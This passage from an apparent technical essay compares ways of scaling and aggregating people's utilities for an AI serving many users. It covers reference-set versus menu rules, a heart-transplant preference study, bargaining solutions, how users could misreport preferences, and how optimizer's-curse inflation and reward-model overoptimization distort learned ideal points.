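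Suppose the planner keeps menu independence and ignores people's preferences about an option outside the menu only if that option is comparable to the others. The planner must again add up 0-to-1 utilities, but each person's worst and best now come from the set of all possible alternatives. This rule, called setting-contingent utilitarianism, bases its scales on a reference set, a fixed list of outcomes that includes ones the AI can't bring about. Ana's greenhouse would have been on the list from the start, so learning to build it would not change her scale.

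The two proofs are similar. For the menu rule, the argument runs as follows:

1. The conditions on lotteries and unanimous preferences imply that the planner maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.
2. Imagine one extra option for each person, which is best for that person and worst for everyone else. Since the planner treats people alike, the planner must be indifferent between these options.
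3. If every scale runs from 0 to 1, this indifference means that everyone's weight is the same.
4. The extra options are comparable to those on the original menu, so removing them leaves the ranking, and therefore the equal weights, in place.

The theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, or eight for Ana and Ben. With fewer than 2n + 1 alternatives, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

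The menu rule gives the wrong answer in the case of the five children. With only x and y on the menu, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins by 4 to 1. Scaling to any two-option menu amounts to a majority vote. The reference-set rule chooses y. If losing a toy lowers a child's score by 0.001 on a scale with death at the bottom, choosing x over y raises the four children's combined score by 0.004 but lowers the fifth child's score by nearly 1.

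Here the bottom of the scale changes the result, but the top can too. Suppose a simple AI can offer either a single tomato plant, worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben, or a bed of flowers, worth 20 to Ben and nothing to Ana. On scales set by the attainable options, the two tie. If the reference set includes a vegetable garden worth 10 to Ana, the tomato plant scores 0.1 and the flowers score much higher.

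Defenders of the attainable best can reply that an AI rarely has so few options. If the feasible set contains every policy the AI could carry out, it probably includes something terrible for each child, and the two rules then give nearly the same results. This reply is weaker for the top of the scale, because a weak AI may have nothing to offer someone whose wishes are hard to satisfy.

Scaling to the menu can also lead an AI to cycle through the same options. Suppose Ana ranks a bench first, a pond second and a swing third. Ben ranks the pond first, the swing second and the bench third, and Carla ranks the swing first, the bench second and the pond third. If an AI considers one replacement at a time, it will swap the pond for the bench, the bench for the swing, and the swing for the pond, each time by two votes to one. Peitler and Schlag recommend the reference-set rule for policymaking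 partly because policymakers often face a sequence of choices between two options. An AI can also avoid the cycle by choosing one policy for the whole sequence, since there is then only one menu.

For bargaining, they recommend the menu rule, arguing that a fair share of the gains depends on what the group can achieve. An AI serving many people resembles both an arbitrator and a policymaker, so this advice does not determine which rule it should use.

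A theorem by Dhillon and Mertens preceded the one about reference sets. Their paper begins with a quotation that makes the same point as the example of the five children: showing that one person's preference is stronger than another's requires comparing the two options with others, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. They therefore dropped from Arrow's condition the requirement that the group's ranking ignore the intensity of preferences. They also implicitly assumed menu independence, as Peitler and Schlag point out, and arrived at the rule that scales utilities over all possible alternatives. Their theorem is often cited for relative utilitarianism in general, but it supports a fixed scale, not one that changes with the feasible set.

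Dhillon and Mertens looked for the weakest axioms that imply the rule, while Peitler and Schlag looked for the strongest axioms that avoid the impossibility. Dhillon and Mertens's older approach ignores an option only if it is redundant, meaning that everybody is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options. This constrains the planner less, but it needs a technical continuity axiom and an intricate proof. It also doesn't cover cases where some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences, which would be common among millions of users if the list of outcomes were short.

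### A fixed scale for heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* applies a fixed scale to the question of which patients on the US waiting list should receive donor hearts. Respondents in earlier surveys chose which of two patients should come first, but respondents here compared the overall results of two allocation systems on six measures: life years gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel.

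The results were hypothetical and did not have to be achievable under any available policy. The range of achievable results changes with the supply of donors, the patient population and clinical practice, and the researchers wanted people's answers to remain valid after such changes. Knowing that an option is close to the best in one feasible set generally reveals little about another set. An accurate estimate of how much a person cares about each measure can be applied to any feasible set.

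Each measure has a fixed range, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. Life years gained run from 5 to 22, for example, and distance runs from 1,000 miles down to 0. A person's utility is a weighted sum of the six scores. The researchers normalize the weights in two ways, and both create an upper anchor that has nothing to do with feasibility:

- If the weights add up to 1, a result at the top of every range is worth 1 to everyone, and one at the bottom of every range is worth 0. Adding up people's utilities is then setting-contingent utilitarianism, with every combination of scores as the reference set.
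- If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the anchor is the person's favourite among results whose squared scores add up to 1. No such result is at the top of more than one range, so the anchor involves a trade-off.

The choice of method affects the group's decision. Someone who cares about only one measure gives it a weight of 1 under either method. Someone who cares equally about that measure and one other gives each a weight of 0.5 under the first method and 0.71 under the second. Averaging the two people's weights gives the shared measure 75 percent of the total under the first method and 71 percent under the second.

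Learning a person's weights took an average of 39.8 comparisons (range 17 to 74), plus 10 to test the result, while Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000. The number is low because the method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a few known measures. The study proves that if utilities can be any function that rises with each measure, the comparisons needed to find the best option for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of measures. Six measures cannot cover everything people ask of a general-purpose AI, so the low number may not apply there.

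Twenty-six people completed the survey, which the researchers had shared with academic communities, and another 22 quit partway. The fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8 percent of the test answers, or 80 percent excluding those in which the person found the two results too close to call. For the 13 people who explained some of their answers in writing, the weighted sum was right 82.3 percent of the time. Language models that were also given the explanations were right at most 79.2 percent of the time.

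The researchers then used data from January to March 2019 to train a policy to maximize the group's average utility, and simulated it on the events of the following nine months. The current US policy achieved 0.66 of the utility of an optimum calculated in hindsight, and the new policy achieved 0.95. Giving each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain achieved 0.92, so most of the improvement over current policy did not require knowing the weights precisely. Calculating the hindsight optimum also involves searching for the best, but the researchers used it only to measure performance, so it did not affect anyone's scale.

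Fixed ranges can also exclude realistic outcomes. In the simulation, the current policy gained 4.53 life years per heart, which is below the bottom of the range. A weighted sum can still score this result by extrapolating, but the survey included no questions about results that poor.

### Whether picking the reference set means picking the weights

In 2019, Sprumont proposed a related rule that takes the reference set as given. Peitler and Schlag object that a planner could then justify nearly any decision by choosing a set that supports it.

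In the garden example, each person's weight is 1 divided by the distance from the worst to the best outcome on the list. With bare ground at the bottom of both scales, vegetables beat flowers whenever Ben's best reference outcome is worth more than 4/3 as much as Ana's, in the units used so far. Someone who wants flowers to win can therefore add a private orchard worth 40 to Ana, and someone who wants vegetables to win can add a lake worth 80 to Ben. But no list gives the mixed garden the highest weighted sum, because a lottery between vegetables and flowers gives both neighbours more.

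Peitler and Schlag respond by allowing only two sets, the menu and everything possible. This leaves less room for manipulation, but someone still has to decide what is possible in each setting. When the setting puts no natural bounds on people's utilities, they recommend the menu rule. An AI that takes open-ended requests seems to be such a case. A list of everything possible for Ana might include a thousand years of perfect health, and how highly she rated that would determine how much her opinion about the garden counted.

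The heart-transplant ranges are much more modest and are the same for everyone, but they still affect how much influence each person has. Suppose each person's weights add up to 1, and the researchers double the range for life years while everyone's preferences stay the same. A given gain in life years then counts half as much as before for someone who cares only about life years, and two thirds as much for someone who had weighted life years and one other measure equally. So the wider range shifts influence away from the people who care most about life years.

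This objection applies less to scales set by the attainable best, because the AI must be able to carry out every option on the menu, whereas designers can add an orchard to a reference set without anyone having to provide one. A reference set therefore needs some procedural protection, such as a rule that its designers must publish the list before they learn whose preferences it favours.

### Making a dollar count the same for everyone

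A scale can also be set without using best outcomes. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the reader who had objected to remote possibilities suggested giving one dollar the same value under every moral theory. Applied to people, this means dividing each person's utilities by the value they place on one more dollar. The AI then needs to know only how people trade small gains against money, and does not have to search for anyone's best outcome.

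Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar depends only on local properties of a utility function, so two very similar functions can get very different weights. The proposer answered that most real decisions involve small changes, and that diminishing returns tie the value of a dollar to the utility function as a whole. This answer is more convincing for an AI that handles everyday errands than for one whose decisions could transform people's lives.

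Economists use this kind of scale when they add up consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Peitler and Schlag compare it with setting-contingent utilitarianism in an example where a monopolist with no production costs sells to equal numbers of students and adults. The reference set contains every price from zero up, so each group's best outcome is getting the product for free.

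| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Price for students | $20 | $30 |
| Price for adults | $35 | $30 |
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' surplus as a share of their best | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' surplus as a share of their best | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Sum of shares | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The single price ranks higher by total surplus, while separate prices rank higher by the fixed reference set. The usual argument for counting in dollars is that the winners could compensate the losers. Adults gain $18,750 from the single price and students lose $7,500, so any payment between those amounts would leave both groups better off. Peitler and Schlag reply that such payments typically don't happen, and that if they did, the two scales would agree.

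The result can also depend on which resource sets the scale. Suppose Ana would pay $3 for a bag of compost and Ben would pay 50 cents. The AI can give Ana a bag or give Ben $2. Ana's gain is larger when measured in dollars (3 versus 2), but Ben's is larger when measured in bags (4 versus 1). Peitler and Schlag use a similar example to prove that the dollar scale violates neutrality, the principle that the labels on options should not affect their ranking. Both of their own rules satisfy neutrality.

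People who care little about the resource cause more trouble. If a dollar is worth a hundredth as much to Ana as to Ben, the scale multiplies all her other preferences by a hundred relative to his. To address this, the proposer suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything one owns. This makes extreme weights less likely, but someone has to choose which goods to include, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference set. The proposer also thought it would be fairly harmless to give a high weight to a theory under which there is nothing to gain, because such a theory would presumably not call for resources. People differ from theories here, because Ana might want nothing that money can buy and still care intensely about where her neighbours plant their trees.

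The proposer had assumed that making a theory better off reduces its weight, but later reported that this was a sign error and that the weight increases. With diminishing returns, a theory that already receives a lot of money gains little from another dollar, and dividing by that small gain produces a large weight.

Suppose an agent has 60 percent confidence in theory A and 40 percent in theory B, and the value of money is logarithmic under both, so an extra dollar is worth 1/x under a theory that receives x dollars. The agent starts by spending $50 on each. When it weights the theories by its confidence in them, the best division is $60 and $40. Recalculating the scale at this division changes the best division to $69 and $31, and recalculating again changes it to $77 and $23. With further recalculation, theory B's share shrinks toward zero.

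Counting Ana and Ben equally avoids this spiral but doesn't correct an unequal start. Suppose Ana has $90, Ben has $10, and both value money logarithmically. On this scale, one more dollar counts the same for each of them, so no transfer looks like an improvement, and doubling Ana's money counts nine times as much as doubling Ben's.

The same error undermined another of the proposer's suggestions, to weight each theory so that its favourite policy scores 1 more than the actual policy. If the agent already follows a theory's favourite policy, almost no gap remains, so that theory gets an enormous weight, which justifies continuing to follow the policy. The proposer withdrew a proof that only one policy could be consistent with its own weights. After the correction, the proposer still considered the dollar scale sane for learning what someone values, but not for handling moral uncertainty.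 Dividing benefits among people seems closer to moral uncertainty, since people compete for what the AI can provide.

### Nash's solution and its independence axiom

Under Nash's solution, learning to build Ana's greenhouse would not change the outcome. The greenhouse has a product of 0, so vegetables still have the highest product, 80. If lotteries are allowed, the best one gives Ana 8 and Ben 10.7 whether or not the greenhouse is available.

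This stability follows from Nash's independence axiom, which requires a rule to keep the same choice when other options disappear from the menu, provided the disagreement point stays the same. The axiom is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", like Arrow's condition, but it is closer to menu independence because it concerns what happens when the menu shrinks.

The argument for the axiom is that choosing vegetables from a menu amounts to judging them at least as good a compromise as anything else on it. Removing the greenhouse doesn't change how the remaining options compare, so vegetables should still be chosen. Any rule that always picks the highest available agreement in a fixed ranking satisfies the axiom. In practice, the axiom also prevents anyone from changing the outcome by adding options that the rule then passes over.

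Critics of Nash's axiom think that removing an option can matter even if nobody would have chosen it. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100, each values money in proportion to the amount, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both give them $50 each. Now suppose Ana can receive at most $50. Nash's solution still gives them $50 each, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ana about $33 and Ben about $67, because the most she could get is now half of what it was. A defender of the axiom will ask why Ana should lose $17 because of sums she was never going to receive. A critic will answer that an equal split gives Ana the most she could get, while Ben gets only half of the most he could get.

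The critic's answer seems stronger if Ana has no use for more than $50, and weaker if somebody has imposed an arbitrary cap on her. But the feasible utilities are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only utilities must treat them alike. Relative utilitarianism responds to the cap in the opposite way from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Without the cap, it ranks all divisions of the $100 equally. With the cap, it gives Ana the full $50, because her lower ideal point makes each of her dollars count for more.

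Nash's solution avoids the impossibility theorem by dropping the condition on lotteries, which leaves it open to Peitler's objection about the coin toss. The solution also violates the monotonicity axiom.

In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, the choice of rule moderately changes how two people divide one unit of a good. Ana's utility equals the amount she gets, and Ben's is his amount raised to the power 0.4, so a small portion gives him much of the utility he would get from the whole unit. Each person's best attainable utility is 1. Ben gets about 22 percent of the good under relative utilitarianism, 29 percent under Nash's solution and 35 percent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

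Without an upper anchor, Nash's solution relies heavily on the disagreement point. If Ben could grow flowers in tubs on his own and get 7 without any agreement, the products for vegetables, the mixed garden and flowers would become 10, 30 and 13, and the mixed garden would win. Relative utilitarianism, with its zero at the disagreement point, would also change its choice, from vegetables to flowers. For an AI with many users, it is often unclear what disagreement would mean. It could be what people would have without the AI, or what they would get if it refused to act. If even one user cannot do better than the disagreement point under any policy, every product is zero, so designers would have to leave that user out of the calculation.

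Nash's solution in effect compares proportional changes in people's gains. Doubling Ana's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 exactly offsets halving Ben's from 10 to 5, even if Ana would hardly notice the difference and Ben would be devastated. Scaling by the attainable best has the same weakness when 0.02 is the most the AI could do for Ana, because her whole scale then covers only that small gain. We can tell how little is at stake for her only by comparing that gain with something outside the AI's available options.

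## How an error in one person's ideal point changes the compromise

To see what a wrong ideal point does, suppose an AI can give Ana and Ben any combination of utilities, neither below 0, that satisfies

u_1² + u_2² ≤ 1,

where u_1 is Ana's true utility and u_2 is Ben's. The efficient combinations form a quarter circle. Both neighbours get 0 if they fail to agree, and each has a true ideal point of 1. Because their positions are symmetric, all the rules in the table below would give each of them 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the AI knew both ideal points.

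Now suppose the AI records Ana's ideal point as 1.5 because its search found a policy that the model of her preferences overrates. Ben's ideal point and the ratings of every compromise on the curve are still correct.

| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Relative utilitarianism | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Minimizing the largest absolute regret | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Nash | 0.71 | 0.71 |

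The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule equalizes the recorded shares, u_1/1.5 and u_2/1, so Ana must get 1.5 times as much as Ben. Putting u_1 = 1.5 × u_2 into the equation of the circle gives 3.25 × u_2² = 1, so Ben gets 0.55 and Ana gets 0.83. By the AI's records, each gets 55 percent of their ideal gain, but Ana actually gets 83 percent of hers.

Relative utilitarianism maximizes u_1/1.5 + u_2, so a unit of Ana's utility counts two thirds as much as a unit of Ben's. On the circle, raising Ana's utility slightly lowers Ben's by u_1/u_2 times as much. The sum stops rising when u_1/u_2 reaches 2/3, so Ben gets 1.5 times as much as Ana, the mirror image of the previous result.

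The third rule is Yu's rule on raw utilities with infinite p. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) identifies it with Chun's equal-loss solution, which leaves both people equally far from their ideal points. Equal losses require 1.5 − u_1 = 1 − u_2, so Ana must get 0.5 more than Ben. Substituting this into the equation of the circle gives 2 × u_2² + u_2 − 0.75 = 0, so Ben gets 0.41 and Ana gets 0.91. Nash's solution maximizes u_1 × u_2, which doesn't depend on either ideal point, so the error doesn't change it.

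### Claims and divisors

Overestimating Ana's ideal point shifts the compromise in her favor under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and regret rules, but against her under relative utilitarianism. The first two rules measure how far each person falls short of their recorded maximum, so raising Ana's maximum makes her seem worse treated than she is. According to Treutlein, the fairness idea behind the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is that someone with a better ideal point should end up better off. Relative utilitarianism uses the ideal point as a divisor, so raising it makes each unit of Ana's utility count for less, and the AI gives up less of Ben's utility to help her.

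Yu's rule applied to shares includes both of these rules as special cases and combines the two effects. In this example, p = 2 gives Ana 0.73 and Ben 0.68, so she gains slightly. Small errors have almost no effect when p is about 1.4.

The two main rules also differ in how much the error reduces the quantity each is meant to maximize. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the smallest true share falls by 22 percent, from 0.71 to 0.55. Under relative utilitarianism, the sum of the true shares falls by only 2 percent, from 1.41 to 1.39. Ana loses 22 percent of her utility under relative utilitarianism too, but Ben's gain offsets most of her loss.

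Larger errors affect the regret rule most. If the AI records Ana's ideal point as 2, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives her 0.89 and Ben 0.45, while the regret rule gives her 1 and Ben 0. If the feasible set also contained outcomes worse for Ben than disagreement, an even larger error would push him below 0. Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil (1992) point out in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* that the equal-loss solution can leave someone worse off than disagreement would.

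In a larger group, the error mostly affects the person it concerns, and the others have little reason to notice it. Suppose ten people can have any utilities whose squares add up to at most 1, and the AI overstates only Ana's ideal point, again by half. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, she gets 41 percent more than she should, and each of the others gets 6 percent less. Under relative utilitarianism, she gets 31 percent less, and each of the others gets 3 percent more.

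### Equal inflation

If the AI overstates each person's gap between the disagreement point and the ideal point by the same factor, the first two rules still choose the same compromise. Multiplying both gaps by 1.5, for example, divides every share by 1.5, which doesn't change which compromise has the largest sum of shares or the largest minimum share. Only the ratio between the two inflation factors matters, so recording 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben has the same effect as recording 1.5 and 1. Underrating Ben's maximum therefore harms him under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule just as overrating Ana's does.

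The regret rule has no such protection, because it compares differences. Suppose we measure Ben's utility in units half the size, so that his true ideal point is 2 and Ana's is still 1. The regret rule then gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 1.6, leaving each 0.4 short of their ideal point. If the AI doubles both ideal points, to 2 and 4, Ben must get 2 more than Ana for their regrets to match, so he gets 2 and she gets nothing. Under this rule, errors cancel when they add the same amount to both ideal points.

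Under the two rules based on shares, inflation can therefore change the compromise when it is unequal, which is likely if the model or the search works better for some people than for others. Even errors of the same absolute size can cause unequal inflation. Adding 0.5 to each person's ideal point inflates it by 50 percent for someone who could gain 1, but by only 5 percent for someone who could gain 10.

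A theorem by Han and colleagues bounds how much the worst-off group's share can suffer when a designer estimates every group's risk and optimum from a sample. The bound is proportional to the largest estimation error divided by the smallest gain available to any group, so one group with little to gain weakens the guarantee for everyone. Under standard conditions, the bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But the theorem requires the estimates to be accurate for every available predictor at once, and a search that finds overrated policies does so where the estimates are inaccurate. Han and colleagues also note that the usual ways of guaranteeing such accuracy don't apply to overparameterized models, which have more parameters than their data can determine.

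### Straight frontiers and short menus

A small error in one person's ideal point has a small effect on a curved frontier, but on a straight one it can determine who gets everything under relative utilitarianism. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a dollar and each person's utility is proportional to the money they get, so that u_1 + u_2 = 1. As with the $100 earlier, relative utilitarianism ranks all efficient divisions equally. If the AI records Ana's ideal point as 1.01 instead of 1, the sum u_1/1.01 + u_2 is highest when Ben gets the whole dollar. If it also records Ben's as 1.02, Ana gets the whole dollar. With only the first error, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give Ana 50.2 cents and the regret rule would give her 50.5 cents.

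A relative utilitarian can reply that no division was better than any other, so the error did no harm. Peitler also allows a tie-breaking rule, which could split the dollar evenly. But if one ideal point is off by 1 percent, the AI no longer calculates a tie, so the rule doesn't apply.

When there are only a few policies to choose from, the compromise can also change abruptly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that the scales change smoothly with the data, but the policy with the highest sum may not. Suppose the AI overestimates Ana's ideal point, which is 10 in the original garden example. Without lotteries, neither rule changes its choice until the estimate reaches 15. Above 15, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule switches from the mixed garden to vegetables, which raises Ana's utility from 6 to 10. Relative utilitarianism switches from vegetables to flowers, which lowers her utility from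 10 to 1. A greenhouse worth 16 to Ana had the same effect on relative utilitarianism earlier, but the switch also happens if the model wrongly estimates that her best policy is worth 16 to her.

### Who gains from a higher maximum

These results also show how Ana could benefit from misleading the AI. She gains under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and regret rules if her maximum seems higher than it is, and under relative utilitarianism if it seems lower. She can tell which way to lie without knowing anything about Ben's preferences. Under Nash's solution, misrepresenting only her maximum doesn't help her, though other lies can.

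Under the two rules based on shares, Ana has to change her maximum relative to the rest of her scale to affect the compromise. If she answers every comparison more consistently, her learned utilities spread out, but her ideal point and her ratings of the compromises grow in proportion, so her shares stay the same. To gain under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, she has to exaggerate how much better her favourite policy is than any likely compromise. She can still do this by any amount if the AI must be able to carry out that policy, because the requirement only restricts which policies she can choose.

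Binois and colleagues recognize that players may be tempted to transform their objectives in this way. They propose replacing utilities with ranks among sampled options, so that everyone's ideal point is first place and exaggeration has no effect if it preserves a person's ranking. In one problem with two objectives, their method chose a compromise that ranked roughly 1,200th of 5,000 options for each player. But with only ranks, the AI can't tell a narrow preference from a strong one, and the result depends on how it samples the options.

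Under relative utilitarianism, Ana does better if she hides how much she likes the greenhouse, because she then gets vegetables instead of flowers. When she and Ben are dividing $100, she can claim to have no use for more than $99. Each of her dollars then counts for slightly more than each of his, so she gets $99. Ben can respond by claiming that $98 is enough for him, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until both claim that $50 is enough.

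At that point neither can gain by changing their claim, provided the AI accepts only claims in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. Ana claims that her first $50 are worth 1/50 per dollar, which adds up to 1, the top of the scale. To take any of that money, Ben would have to claim that his dollars beyond the fiftieth are worth more than 1/50 each. His first 50 dollars would then have to be worth at least as much, so his total would exceed 1, which the scale doesn't allow. The lying therefore ends in an equal split.

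*Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) proves a more general result for any number of people dividing several goods. Some set of misreports always leaves nobody with a reason to change their own report and leads to the division that would result if everyone had the same budget and traded at market prices. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) had already proved this for two people under a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

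*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reviews the case where everyone knows what the others prefer but not how they feel about risk. Under both of those rules, a person gains by pretending to be less averse to risk. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben divide one unit of a good, and a small portion easily satisfies Ben. If he claims to value the good in proportion to the amount, as Ana does, he gets half under either rule instead of about a third. His true maximum stays the same, but his claim makes a small portion seem to leave him further from it.

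These results are less reassuring for an AI that follows one policy for everyone, because such a policy resembles a public good more than goods to divide. Kıbrıs extends the analysis to public goods, but needs extra assumptions even for two people. He gives an example where those assumptions don't hold and the rule is discontinuous. In it, misreporting leads to a wasteful outcome that neither person can improve by changing their own report.

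### Lies that exploit knowledge of others

Someone who knows the other person's preferences can do much more than adjust a maximum. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that such a person can force any single outcome that both prefer to disagreement, under either Nash's solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In the garden example without lotteries, Ben can claim that he likes vegetables and the mixed garden less than bare ground. Flowers are then the only possible agreement, and Ana gets 1.

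Forcing an outcome that isn't the liar's favourite is harder under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because rejecting everything else also lowers the liar's recorded maximum. In Armstrong's solution, the liar claims to love something the other person hates. This keeps the maximum high without adding an agreement both people would accept. If both people lie like this, they usually end up at the disagreement point.

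Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* extends the argument to all bargaining rules. A liar who knows an honest person's preferences can get any outcome that the rule could produce between that person and some possible partner. Choosing a dictator at random gives everyone a reason to be honest, but it sacrifices most of the gains from compromise. On the quarter circle, Ana and Ben would each expect 0.5 instead of 0.71. Armstrong suggests that lying is harder when people don't know one another's preferences or when many people take part, and both conditions hold for a large AI system.

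*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in AI training, where several people each supply comparisons and the learned rewards are combined directly, without anchors. If the method maximizes average reward, one person can reduce the group's welfare almost to zero by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The paper also proves that if honesty is always each person's best choice under a method, then with k people that method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Such a method must in effect either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options.

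Their own proposal fits a separate set of feature weights to each person's comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature. One exaggerated weight can't move the median far. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, as long as the comparisons cover the possible policies well. This guarantee assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently, which it can't do in Ana and Ben's garden because more vegetables mean fewer flowers.

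## Whether the learned maximum overstates a person's true best

Ana and Ben may answer every question honestly and still end up with the wrong ideal points. When an AI rates many policies and records the highest rating, that rating tends to be too high, because a policy can be rated highest either because it is good or because the model overrates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. A manager who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if the individual estimates are unbiased.

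### Why the highest estimate is too high on average

Let π* be the policy that is truly best for Ana, so that U(π*) is her ideal point, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each policy's estimate equals its true utility on average. The proof, which follows Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), takes three steps:

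1. Û(π̂) is at least Û(π*), because no policy has a higher estimate than π̂.
2. The average of Û(π*) is U(π*), because the estimate for π* is unbiased.
3. The average of Û(π̂) is therefore at least U(π*).

So inflation is never negative on average, and it is positive if errors sometimes push another policy's estimate above that of π*. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this inflation the "global" winner's curse. They use "selective" winner's curse for the gap between the estimate and what Ana would actually get.

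In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and the errors in their estimated values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. All of this is overstatement, because every option is worth 0 and the manager loses nothing by picking one over another.

When the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the average gap is 0.54. The original paper gave the average gap as 0.22, which *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributed to a simulation error. But 0.22 is about right for the inflation, since the highest estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, so the gap here is more than twice the inflation.

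Errors that affect all policies equally cancel out. If the model's scores are all 2 too high, the difference between the scores of Ana's ideal point and her disagreement point is still correct. Smith and Winkler expect estimates to share some of their error in practice, because they often share assumptions, and this reduces the inflation.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the overstatement, because best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and that response's score is too high on average.

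### How much of a high rating is real

Suppose a policy's rating is X + Z, where X is its true utility and Z is an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of 0. Gao and colleagues prove that a policy with rating r then has an expected true utility of

r × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the errors vary as much as the true utilities do, only half of a high rating is real.

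Suppose the AI chooses among 1,000 candidate policies, whose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 for both Ana and Ben. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so both people have an ideal point of about 3.24. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in Ana's model and 1 in Ben's, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, for Ana and √2, or 1.41, for Ben. Multiplying these by 3.24 gives highest ratings of about 3.6 for Ana and 4.6 for Ben. On average, true utility makes up 80% of a high rating for Ana and 50% for Ben, so the chosen policies have true utilities of about 2.9 for Ana and 2.3 for Ben.

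| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the model's errors | 0.5 | 1 |
| Choices between random pairs that the model predicts | 85% | 75% |
| True ideal point | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Estimated ideal point | 3.62 | 4.58 |
| True utility of the chosen policy | 2.90 | 2.29 |
| Inflation | 12% | 41% |

Ben's model might be worse because he made fewer comparisons, perhaps a quarter as many as Ana, since random errors typically halve when the data quadruples. He may also have answered less consistently. Either way, his estimated ideal point is 26 percent higher than hers, although their true ideal points are equal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would then favour Ben, and relative utilitarianism would favour Ana.

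In this example, the estimated ideal point is √(1 + Var(Z)/Var(X)) times the true one, however many candidates there are. The percentage overstatement does depend on the disagreement point, which here is as good as the average candidate. If the disagreement point were 2 units lower for both people, the AI would overstate their ideal gains by 7 and 26 percent.

A model's accuracy gives a rough idea of how much inflation to expect. Suppose a person always picks the better of two random candidates, and the model predicts a fraction q of these choices. With normally distributed errors, the estimated ideal point is 1/cos(180° × (1 − q)) times the true one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, and even the best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 percent in every domain. An accuracy of 76 percent corresponds to about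 37 percent inflation. The comparison is loose because the benchmark's pairs are not random draws from a single policy.

### The 2022 experiment with a gold model

Real errors need not be normal or independent of true utility. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured their effects with a gold model of 6 billion parameters in place of a person, because collecting so many human judgments would have been too expensive. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside a tenth for testing. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized against each one using best-of-n (with n up to 60,000) and reinforcement learning.

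The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the average gold score relative to that policy. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and on the search method. A larger α makes the curve rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it decline sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that point, if the formula still holds, optimization leaves the person worse off than no optimization. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

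Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They think the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The more capable policy was therefore no less prone to overoptimization, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

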